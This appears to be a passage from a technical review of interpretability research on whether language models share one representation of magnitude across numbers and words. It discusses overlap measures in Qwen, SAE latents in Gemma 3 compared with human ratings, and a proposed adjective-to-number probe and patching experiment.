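In the mathematical version of Qwen, the overlap was below 0.2 for most pairs of tasks. It was higher, at 0.36 to 0.42, for closely related tasks such as naming the number before or after another. A second measure used the linear combinations of two tasks' activations that correlate most strongly with each other. These correlations averaged 0.80 to 0.90 for most pairs.

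Parallel codes would produce low overlap with high correlation. If a model stores magnitude m as (m, 0) in one task and as (0, m) in another, the overlap is 0 and the best correlation is 1. Hu and colleagues similarly argue that the tasks share the relations between numbers, not their positions.

Part of the separation may come from the wording. The overlap calculation used activations from individual sentences, and each task had its own five sentences. The main directions for a task can therefore reflect differences between its sentences as well as between its numbers. The second measure tends to be too high when there are few examples, because it uses the best match found. This could be a substantial problem with only nine numbers. However, odd and even numbers and primes gave lower scores, so a high score wasn't guaranteed.

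The results for properties suggest that magnitude has its own direction within a task. In the mathematical Qwen model, the direction separating odd from even numbers was 88.8° from the magnitude direction. The direction separating primes from composites was 68.8° from it, which makes sense because primes become rarer as numbers get larger. The same odd–even axis worked for digits and number words. These results don't show whether the model converts a number from one task's subspace to another's when a question requires both. Testing that would require patching between tasks, with and without a fitted matrix.

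### Human ratings of magnitude

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, looked for magnitude without using numbers. They used people's ratings of 751 English nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, emotion and morality. Space, quantity and time are the three that concern magnitude. The researchers then looked for latents whose activation followed the ratings, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the 4- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models.

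For most dimensions, the best latent had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with human ratings. The magnitude dimensions had weaker correlations, and Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that this may be because these dimensions are more abstract. The search may also have missed latents that respond mainly to amounts. The researchers chose candidate latents using 426 nouns related to the senses, internal states, social life or abstract ideas, with no separate group for magnitude.

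However, the models' own ratings show a similar pattern. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate the same nouns, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.63 for magnitude, 0.84 for the senses and 0.83 for social content. For Gemma 3 12B, the correlation for magnitude (0.55) was lower than for social content (0.81) but higher than for the senses (0.33). This task involved no latents, so the choice of candidate latents can't explain the weaker results for magnitude.

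These ratings measure how strongly people related a word to quantity, space or time, not how large an amount the word implied. "Inch" and "mile" could both have high ratings for space, even though a mile is far longer. A latent that followed the ratings perfectly would indicate that a word concerns magnitude without placing it on a scale. The weak matches are therefore little evidence against a common code. One latent that followed all three dimensions would suggest a shared category for magnitude, but showing that it encodes "how much" would still require a test with large and small amounts.

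### A test between adjectives and numbers

A limited search found no experiment with a probe trained on adjectives and tested on numbers, or the reverse. The known examples of transfer stay within one kind of expression. The direction from "good" to "awesome" in BERT helps to rank other adjectives, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's antonym features work in several languages.

The simplest version of the missing experiment would use pairs of sentences such as "The parcel is heavy." and "The parcel weighs 40 kg." A researcher would record the activation at the full stop, which is the same token in both. The adjectives should cover both ends of each scale, and people should rate the amount each one implies. The measurements should include numbers of similar size with different digits, so that the probe can't rely on the first digit or the number of digits.

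A researcher would train a probe on measurements of weight and length. Testing it on adjectives for weight and length would show whether words and numbers share a representation within one scale, and testing it on adjectives for price and duration would show whether they share one across scales. The researcher should use a third set of sentences to choose the layer, and should also repeat the experiment in reverse, training on adjectives and testing on measurements.

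A test for a magnitude direction needs words from both ends of the scale, because an intensity direction could otherwise be mistaken for one. A magnitude direction would separate "tiny" from "huge", while an intensity or rarity direction would group them together. Pleasantness needs a different control, such as comparing wages with prices. Most people like high wages but dislike high prices, so a pleasantness direction should order the words for these two scales in opposite ways, while a magnitude direction should order both from low to high.

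If the probe transferred, patching would test whether the model uses the direction. The base prompt could be "Parcel A weighs 2 kg. Parcel B weighs 40 kg. The heavier one is parcel", which should lead to "B". In the source prompt, parcel A would be heavy and parcel B light, which should lead to "A". The researcher would patch the activation at the end of each parcel's description, before the model has combined the two descriptions.

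Van Opstal and Verguts's question about the scale factor matters here, because it isn't obvious which weight in kilograms corresponds to "heavy". One solution is to match relative positions. Let v̂ be the direction, scaled to length 1, and let p be the projection of "heavy" on it. If adjectives have an average projection of μ_a with standard deviation σ_a, and measurements have μ_n and σ_n, the patch is

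h′ = h_base + [μ_n + σ_n(p − μ_a)/σ_a − h_base · v̂] v̂

An adjective one standard deviation above the average adjective would then replace a measurement with one that is one standard deviation above the average measurement. Copying p without this adjustment would test the stronger claim that adjectives and numbers have the same values on a common scale. Heinzerling and Inui similarly ask whether a change of 100 years in a person's birth year would correspond to a change of 100 metres in elevation or to a change as large for elevations as 100 years is for birth years.

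The experiment would need several comparisons to be convincing. Patching from one measurement prompt to another would show how well the method works at best. A direction of the same strength built from unrelated words would again be the control. When the prompt asks for the lighter parcel, the answer should instead change from "A" to "B", which would rule out a direction that merely makes the answer "A" more likely.

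If patches from adjectives worked almost as well as patches from measurements, and also worked between weight and price, that would be strong evidence for a common code. If they worked only after the researcher fitted a matrix to some scales and applied it to others, the model would have parallel codes. If they worked only for certain words or ranges of numbers, that would suggest rules specific to those words or ranges.

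The model might also form a common code for numbers and words only when a question requires one. It can compare 2 kg with 40 kg without relating either to "heavy", but to complete "Parcel A weighs 40 kg. Parcel B is light. The heavier one is parcel", it has to relate a number to a word. Repeating the tests on these mixed questions would show whether the model uses a common code when it makes the comparison, even if it represents numbers and words separately everywhere else.
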